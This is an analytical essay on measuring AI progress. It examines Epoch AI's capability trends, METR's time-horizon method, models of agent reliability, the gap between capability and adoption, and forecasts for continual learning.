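The rate of 6 points a year is based on ten record-setting models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The rate of 14 points a year is based on thirteen such models, from September 2024 to June 2026. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its comparison is largely between two periods. Other changes between them, such as in spending on training, could also have contributed to the faster pace.

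Reasoning models also started from a higher level. In September 2024 their trend line was already almost five points above the one for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. A forecaster who fits a single line to both periods counts this one-off jump as part of the yearly rate.

In an earlier report, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools. Laboratories had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change in pace.

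A single number per model also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. When almost every model scores near zero on a new test, the scores show that the test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. Dates predicted from those estimates would tend to be too late.

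The pace may have increased again since late 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic has moved up the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Epoch AI's own figures give a similar ratio. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026.

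Part of that was catching up, since Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5, while Fable 5 led the index. No model from any laboratory had beaten Fable 5 in the data to mid-August, and the trend line had moved two points above it. That gap is within the normal scatter, but there was no sign of a general speed-up by then. METR also had evidence from inside Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check most of it because the company redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

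### METR's time horizon

METR introduced a different measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expresses ability as the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the same task takes a skilled person. METR calculates it like this:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the original set, people needed anything from one second to 16 hours for them.
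2. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks. METR takes an average (the geometric mean) of their successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no good timings.
3. The AI attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*, where *p* is the AI's chance of success and *t* is the human time. The time horizon is the *t* at which *p* is 50%.

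If α is 4, β is 0.5 and *t* is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes. The same AI would succeed 82% of the time on 32-minute tasks and 18% of the time on 34-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% success rate reflects inconsistency both across tasks and across attempts at the same task. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people whose times set the task lengths had no previous knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

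The March 2025 paper estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from one hour to a 40-hour working week, which is 5.3 doublings.

| Trend since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | One hour to 40 hours, at the version 1.1 rate |
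|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 2.9 years |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.9 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.3 years |

Version 1.1 has no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its trend since 2019 uses the earlier ones. Its trend since 2024 covers less than two years of models.

| Released | Model | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
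| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | – |

The first four rows come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By then METR had corrected a statistical mistake. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the mistake had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered them by up to 20%.

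The range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR's tasks were themselves close to saturation. The method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's David Rein stressed that the estimate was very noisy, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A separate set of tests, which measures horizons when models answer without first writing out their reasoning, has the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of its 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had saturated four.

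Longer tasks solve the problem, but timing people on them is increasingly expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR has mostly estimated how long tasks take people instead. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more.

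METR added longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The table gives a similar rate, with the horizon rising from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 40 hours for Astra, or 5.3 doublings in about nineteen months. This check is loose because the two estimates come from different sets of tasks.

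### Scores without a natural unit

Saying that "progress has doubled" requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that AI has no such scale. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it does not show how much better. If a test measured whether an AI could make scientific breakthroughs, the first success would matter far more than later gains in the success rate.

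The choice of scale can change how gains compare, even when the scores stay the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compares six models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with their results on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the log-odds scale that Ho and colleagues' curve implies, a gain on the old test went with an almost equal gain on the new one. In percentage points, the gain on the new test was about 1.3 times as large. Neither scale is obviously right, so the exact ratio between 6 and 14 points a year depends partly on which scale is used.

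METR's unit, human time, is easy to understand, but equal multiples of it are not equal steps for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the fast growth since 2024, because horizons passed through much of that range in nine months, from about six minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

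The flat stretch cannot explain all of the rapid growth. Between February and November 2025, the horizon grew from one hour to about five, entirely above that stretch, and still doubled about every four months.

This objection also applies less to lags than to growth rates. Stretching or squeezing the capability scale does not change the day a model first scored 90% on a particular test. The choice of scale matters when a forecaster extends a line to a score no model has reached, because a trend that is straight on one scale will curve on another.

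### Chosen tasks, changing versions and few sources

Designers want tests that current models fail, and some discard every question that a leading model answers correctly. This can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. The designer runs it once and keeps the 500 or so questions it missed. The model starts with a score of 0% on the published test, but it will score about 50% if it tries again. Designers also tend to leave out tasks far beyond current models, since a test on which every model scores zero cannot rank them. The remaining tasks are only slightly too hard for current models, so AI is likely to master them soonest. Lags measured from a benchmark's release are therefore probably shorter than those for abilities chosen without looking at what AI can already do.

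Revising a test can also change the trend it shows. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compares seven models that METR measured with both the old and new versions of its tasks. A doubling in the old estimates corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase in the new ones, although with so few models the true figure could be from 2.0 to 2.6. METR's new estimates were 35% and 57% lower for two versions of GPT-4 and 55% higher for GPT-5, which made progress since 2023 look about a fifth faster. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. On the same tasks, that change alone moved the estimate for GPT-4o from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes.

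Much of the evidence also comes from one organisation, METR. Its time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit, which ran to 12 August 2026. Those 52 share tasks, procedures and statistical choices, so they may also share errors. The audit had selected its 62 AI systems for an analysis of computing power and capability, and METR's share of all published results would be much smaller. Only seven of the systems had both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used to train them, so it is hard to tell from the public record how much of the shortening in lags came from scale-up and how much from better methods.

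Ho and colleagues' method provides a partial check on METR's results, since it draws on many benchmarks by other groups. They used part of METR's data to estimate how capability relates to time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the remaining models. Capability explained about 85% of the variation in time horizon. Combined with this relationship, their capability trend implies that the horizon doubles every four to five months. The two measures still overlap considerably, including in the models they cover and their emphasis on programming and mathematics.

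### Which lags hold up

The finding that horizons have doubled every few months is more secure than the estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) tested how errors in METR's human timings would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed far more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

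A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings. With a doubling every four months, that shifts the date on which AI reached eight-hour tasks by about five months in either direction. For well-specified software tasks, a forecaster can therefore date past milestones to within about half a year and be fairly confident that recent lags are shorter than those before 2023.

Lags in other fields are much less certain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas such as self-driving and computer use, with weaker data. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some field were 100 times shorter than in software, that field would be 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years if horizons double every four months and nearly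 four years if they double every seven.

Work that depends on judgement does not yet have a trend to extend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks in METR's November update. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A result of zero is at the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a model about to succeed gets the same score as one that is years away.

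## From working sometimes to working reliably

In early 2026, METR's test set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. AI had already been shown to do a day's programming, but a customer who gave it a day's work still had to check all of it.

### A constant rate of failure

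The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the simplest explanation of this gap in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, where task length is the time a skilled person would need. The agent's chance of success would then fall exponentially with task length, and METR's 50% time horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

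Under this model, the task length that an agent completes with probability *p* is

*T*(*p*) = *T*(50%) × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2.

Under the formula, the task length at 80% success is 0.32 times the length at 50% success, because ln(1/0.8) / ln 2 = 0.223 / 0.693. If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, the formula also gives the time it will take agents to go from completing a task half the time to completing it more reliably.

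| Success rate | Task length, compared with the 50% length | Wait if horizons double every 4 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | About a third | 6.5 months | 11 months |
| 90% | About a seventh | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 38 months | 66 months |

The wait is long because each doubling of the horizon halves the failure rate, and halving a small failure rate adds few successes. On a task that starts at 50%, successive doublings bring the success rate to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Going from 1% to 50% takes only 2.7 doublings, while going from 50% to 99% takes 6.1. METR's own logistic curve is symmetrical, so under it both steps take the same number of doublings.

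A constant failure rate would be expected if a task were a chain of steps, each of which could end the attempt. Ord took this model's fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### How well the model fits

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. The model implies that they should be three times shorter than the 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found in METR's original paper that they were four to six times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR's evaluation as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

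But the two horizons have grown at nearly the same pace, doubling every 207 and 204 days in the original paper. This matters more to a forecaster, because an 80% horizon then follows a 50% horizon after a fairly steady delay. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The success rate on tasks as long as those GPT-5 completed half the time in August 2025 had therefore risen above 80% within nine months. If horizons double every four months, Ord's formula predicts a delay of six and a half months, and the measured ratio between GPT-5's two horizons implies almost ten. The check is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. On the newer set, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 3.6 hours, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon had not quite reached that length.

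A constant failure rate fits people's results less well than AI's. In METR's data, people's success rate fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would put it near 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the figures may mix strong and weak programmers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

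Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty for some kinds of work. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours. Time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks.

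In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. He had seen METR's results refitted with a Weibull curve, which has the form

success = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*).

Here *t* is the task's length and λ sets the scale. A *k* of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower *k* means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a *k* of about 0.37.

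For a given 50% horizon, a failure rate that falls as a task goes on makes high reliability harder to reach, because more of the failures come early and affect short tasks too. With a *k* of 0.6, the 99% length shrinks from 1/69 of the 50% length to about 1/1,160, and the wait from 50% to 99% grows from 24 months to 41 at the faster rate of doubling. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a 99% length 20 times as long as the Weibull does. That difference amounts to 17 months of progress, and Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right at 99%.

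More data of the same kind would not show whether the failure rate really falls during a task. If each task has a constant failure rate but some tasks have higher rates than others, an agent's successes on long tasks will mostly be on the easy ones. Its success rate will then drop more slowly with length than it would if all tasks had the same rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, simulated this and got a *k* of 0.53, about as low as for real agents. Zhao also proved that no logistic or Weibull curve of success against length can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

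If an agent's failure rate stayed constant throughout a task, the length at which it succeeds on the same task four times in a row would be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found it only about 2.3 times shorter, which in Zhao's model implies that the failure rate rises during a task. This inference assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task, but Zhao's own experiments are evidence against that assumption. When Zhao asked two open reasoning models for twice as many steps, they did worse on the same first steps. A large part of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt.

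The repeated runs are useful to a buyer even if the theory stays unsettled. Nguyen and Fithian report that 83% of the sets of runs on a task in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if each run were independent. A model that works half the time therefore mostly works every time on some tasks and never on others, and a user can learn which are which. Opus 4.6 was an exception on the longest tasks. It had mixed results on ten of the 19, so a user could not have relied on one good result near the limit of its ability.

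Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. An agent would need about 300 straight successes to show, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. Most benchmarks contain too many faulty tasks to show this. For example, 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service test, turned out to contain errors.

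### Driverless cars and the "nines"

Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI work until 2022, made a similar argument from experience. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, quoted in *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, he called progress on driverless cars a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, working 99% of the time is the second, and 99.9% is the third. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, and he thought Tesla had gained two or three in his five years there.

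That is 20 to 30 months per nine. Ord's original model also implies a steady pace, since each further nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, which takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon. This comes to 13 months per nine if horizons double every four months and 23 months if they double every seven.

The early history of driverless cars fits the claim that the first nine of reliability comes quickly. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle travelled 7.3 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and all but one of the 23 finalists beat the previous year's best distance. Two years later six teams completed a course through mock city streets with moving traffic.

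Vehicles in DARPA's desert race went from covering 7 miles to finishing the full course in nineteen months, but removing the driver from public service took much longer. Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone in a Google car in Austin in October 2015. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened rides without a safety driver to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, fifteen years after the first vehicles finished the DARPA race.

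Waymo's reports to California's motor vehicle department allow a rough check on the pace in between. During tests in the year or so to November 2015, a person took over, or the software handed back control, once every 1,244 miles. In 2020 this happened once every 29,945 miles. That is a 24-fold improvement, or about 1.4 nines in five years, which is slower than Karpathy's estimate for Tesla. Progress was uneven, with almost no gain between 2016 and 2017. Companies had some freedom over which events to report, and Waymo kept changing where it drove, so these figures are weak evidence about any single year. They cannot show that each nine took equal work, because Waymo's staff and budget grew.

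By February 2026, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By the company's own analysis, they had about 90% fewer crashes that caused serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. That distance is too short to support strong conclusions about deaths, since there is only about one death per 80 million miles on US roads.

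Rare situations still caused trouble. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights and left Waymo cars stopped at junctions. The same month the company recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. In October 2025 Karpathy had said that self-driving was nowhere near done and that even Waymo had very few cars.

Failures are less serious for most AI agents than for self-driving cars. One bad accident can end a self-driving car programme, as it did for Cruise, which lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. A programmer can test an agent's code and discard it if it fails. But Karpathy thought professional software had some of the same high stakes as driving, and exempted only casual coding. His nines of reliability are therefore a better guide to agents that send payments or change databases than to agents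 that write drafts.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models to find out whether agents are becoming more reliable as well as more accurate. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks an assistant to browse the web and work with files, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that had no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. They then reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as the format of dates. They also asked each agent how confident it was in each result.

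They combined these results into scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and averaged the three. Over the two years, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. It may have risen more on τ-bench because customer service tasks follow a fixed structure, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong.

Some parts of reliability improved more than others. Recent models broke the rules of the airline tasks less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their stated confidence also came closer to their average success rate. But on GAIA they became no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and users need that to know what to check. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but some of them failed when a user reworded the request.

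Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. This is partly a matter of definition. For an agent that succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, the study scores consistency as

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds five times out of five gets a consistency score of 1, and so does one that fails all five times. Four successes out of five give 0.36. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score falls from 1 to 0, although it has become more capable. Some of the weak progress in consistency may therefore come from new models starting to solve tasks that older ones always failed. A buyer would want a separate consistency score for tasks the agent can already do.

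The study excludes safety from the average, because a good average could hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, also points out that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. It adds that agents acting on the outside world must be able to recover from failures and that people must be able to keep control of them.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, and checking an agent's attempt takes ten minutes. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and the person redoes every failed job, the average time is 10 + 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes. An agent that succeeds half the time is already useful, because it cuts the average to 40 minutes. If the only way to check the work is to redo it, the same agent saves nothing until its user trusts it enough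 to stop checking, which may take a success rate of 99% or 99.9%. Programmers can check code quickly with tests, which helps explain how coding assistants spread while they still made many mistakes.

### Missing ability or slow adoption

Patel wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the most optimistic forecasters expected, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics expected. He attributed this gap to abilities the models lacked, above all learning on the job, and dismissed slow adoption by companies as an excuse. He argued that if models were as capable as human employees, companies would take them on faster than they hire people, because a model can read all of a firm's files within minutes and the firm can run as many copies as it likes once one has learned a job.

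Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, gave the opposing explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting those products adopted, and argue that adoption moves as fast as people and organisations change their habits, procedures and laws. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours involved it. They expect adoption to be even slower in high-stakes work, because mistakes there do more harm and regulators want evidence of safety.

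The two positions overlap more than Patel's wording suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor count unreliability among the reasons for slow adoption, and both co-authored the study by Rabanser and colleagues. But if models reached human reliability tomorrow, Patel expects that companies would adopt them very quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that adoption would take decades.

One way to separate the explanations is to look at the AI laboratories, where adoption is easiest. They have the expertise, access and incentive to hand work to their own models, so if those models still fall short there, slow adoption cannot be the main reason. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of real tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google with the length METR's trend implies for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the trend implied tasks 33 times as long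 as those completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those completed at Google. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap equals about 20 months of progress. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models performed worse on work its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. This may be partly because employees trust a better model with harder and vaguer jobs. The METR figures are also estimated from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, not measured directly.

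Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met its standard for an employee. For unsupervised work, these results favour Patel's explanation.

An experiment can also hold adoption fixed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the four-month-older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to persuade a manager or rewrite a procedure, so the gain came from the model. The result is also evidence against the idea that models are becoming only more impressive, at least on a task that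 can be scored by timing a program, though the study was a pilot with only that one task.

The opposite experiment would hold the model fixed and let time pass. If firms kept getting more out of the same model each year, their gains would show how much adoption had been holding them back. If their output rose only when they switched to a newer model, Patel would be right. Companies that run models with downloadable weights could supply this evidence, because no developer can update or withdraw the copy they use.

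## Continual learning: what the precedent is said to show, and what happened in 2026

Patel thinks the ability language models lack most is learning on the job. A model starts every job with the weights it was released with. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that most jobs consist of many such small tasks, which differ between workplaces and from day to day, and that building a training pipeline for each would cost more than it saved.

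Continual learning would remove this limit. Patel bases his forecast of how long it will take on the history of in-context learning.

### Where a model can store what it learns

Laboratories freeze a model's weights before they release it. Continuing to train it only on new material would overwrite older knowledge. Researchers described this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in small neural networks in 1989. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, reports some evidence that larger language models forget more.

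*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark released in October, describes all learning by AI agents with one formula:

(θ′, *s*′) = *U*(θ, *s*, *e*).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *s* for everything the agent keeps outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, and *e* for its new experience. The update *U* can change θ, *s* or both. If the weights are frozen, θ′ = θ and anything the agent learns has to be stored in *s*.

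Notes use few resources and are easy to inspect or delete, but the model has to find and reread them each time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that changing the weights could achieve something different in kind by giving a model abstractions it lacked. The table shows the main approaches that Transformer describes.

| Method | How it works | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Notes or a searchable database | The system saves text and later puts the relevant parts into the model's context | None |
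| Mixed retraining | The developer blends new training material with old to limit forgetting | The model's own |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | The developer trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model | Only the extra ones |
| Titans (Google, 2024) | A small memory module updates itself when something surprising happens | Only the module's |
| Nested Learning (Google, 2025) | Some layers change quickly to take in new information, others slowly to prevent forgetting | The model's own, at different speeds |

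LoRA works well for small updates but not for large changes in skill. In February 2026, Sakana AI published a faster variant in which a second network produces the extra weights from a document, without a separate training run.

Nested Learning attracted the most attention, but its test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that the method probably just made models forget a little less. Google had not tested whether HOPE could acquire new skills in realistic settings, and the paper's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that his results were enough. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. He calls forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he has not yet shown this in a large language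 model. He has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously.

### Patel's argument from in-context learning

Patel's argument of December 2025 can be set out in six steps:

1. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, but it did not solve in-context learning.
2. More than five years later, models still had plenty of progress to make, from comprehension to context length.
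3. Continual learning will develop in a similar way, through gradual improvement.
4. Laboratories will therefore probably release something they call continual learning in 2026, and it will be real progress.
5. Learning as well as a person does may take another 5 to 10 years.
6. Rivals will work out how the first version was built, copy it and slightly improve it, so the first laboratory to succeed will not gain a runaway lead.

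The history of in-context learning supports the second step. In late 2026 the best result on *CL-bench*, which tests learning from unfamiliar documents, was still only about 28%.

The estimate of 5 to 10 years has less support. In December 2025, in-context learning was still unfinished five and a half years after GPT-3. If continual learning takes as long, it will need more than five and a half years. An unfinished case sets no upper limit, so the figure of 10 years must come from Patel's judgement. The precedent also shows shorter lags if the standard is lower. Models could follow everyday instructions less than two years after GPT-3, and they matched fine-tuning on some tasks after almost four.

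It is also unclear when to start counting. Patel counts from about 2026, which puts human-level continual learning between roughly 2031 and 2036. But according to *Continual Learning Exam*, by 2023 researchers had built agents that kept lessons and reusable skills from earlier attempts. If those agents were the first demonstration, the same lag would end between 2028 and 2033.

The third step, that the two abilities will develop alike, is the weakest. Brown and colleagues had a curve showing that in-context learning improved with model size, so laboratories knew to train larger models next. Nobody has published a comparable curve for continual learning, and if larger models do forget more, scaling up could make learning in the weights harder. The pace of in-context learning is therefore weak evidence about the pace of continual learning. Continual learning won't necessarily take longer, since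 one good method could bring rapid progress, as reinforcement learning did for reasoning.

### Arguments for a shorter wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that past lags between a method's invention and its large-scale use overstate the next one. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later. Alexander writes that most of those five years went into scaling up, which laboratories have already done. If someone invents a better method in 2030, he argues, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train it with enough computing power for a model the size of a human brain. The fast progress of reasoning models supports his argument, since laboratories already had the computers to train them.

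The dates support only part of this argument. About three years passed between the transformer and GPT-3, and scale-up accounts for much of that time. Another two and a half years passed before ChatGPT, and the decisive change then was training models to follow instructions. Without the scale-up, then, the wait for a popular product would have been about two and a half years instead of five. That is still much shorter than the 5 to 10 years Patel forecasts, but his forecast is for human-level learning, which in-context learning has not reached despite four years of heavy spending since ChatGPT.

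Computing power may also help less with continual learning than it did with reasoning. A laboratory can run millions of attempts at a mathematics problem in parallel. But to find out whether an agent keeps improving over three months in a real job, the laboratory has to wait three months or build a convincing simulation of the job.

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the human brain, predicted an even shorter lag. He thinks language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that the human brain has, and he expects someone to discover it eventually. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to build up to human understanding without that help, so most of the research would come before it did anything impressive. After that, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about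 two years to reach superintelligence, meaning the ability to figure things out much better and faster than people in practically every field. He also guesses that training it would take a single gaming graphics card.

Readers of his essay raised several objections. One commenter argued that a weaker version of any new method would come first, and that developers would combine it with language models, making the jump more gradual. The central ideas of language models would also fit in a short guide, yet they took many years to develop. Chess and Go programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill. The commenter estimated that for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, going from a skilled human level to far above the best human took 30 to 300 times as much computation. Another commenter added that because evolution works in small steps, the brain must consist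 of many innovations that were each useful on their own.

Byrnes replied that the weaker versions would exist but would not impress anyone, because they would do nothing language models couldn't already do. This makes his claim hard to test in advance, since the lag starts only when the new system can do something language models can't, and language models keep improving. A third participant defended him with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it through many cruder machines, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

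The two sides' estimates of timing overlap. The first commenter expected the transition to take six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, and Byrnes's range was zero to two years. They disagree more about whether the early versions would be visible and useful. If Byrnes is right, past refinement lags are of little use for predicting the next paradigm, because nearly all the improvement would happen before anyone noticed a first demonstration. But his argument is about a kind of AI that does not yet exist, and it gives no reason to expect language models to acquire continual learning suddenly.

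Two people at Anthropic expected continual learning to be solved soon within the current paradigm. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The best reason to take them seriously is that they could see experiments that outsiders could not. But they also had a commercial interest in optimism, and Transformer's account includes neither the evidence nor a definition of "satisfying".

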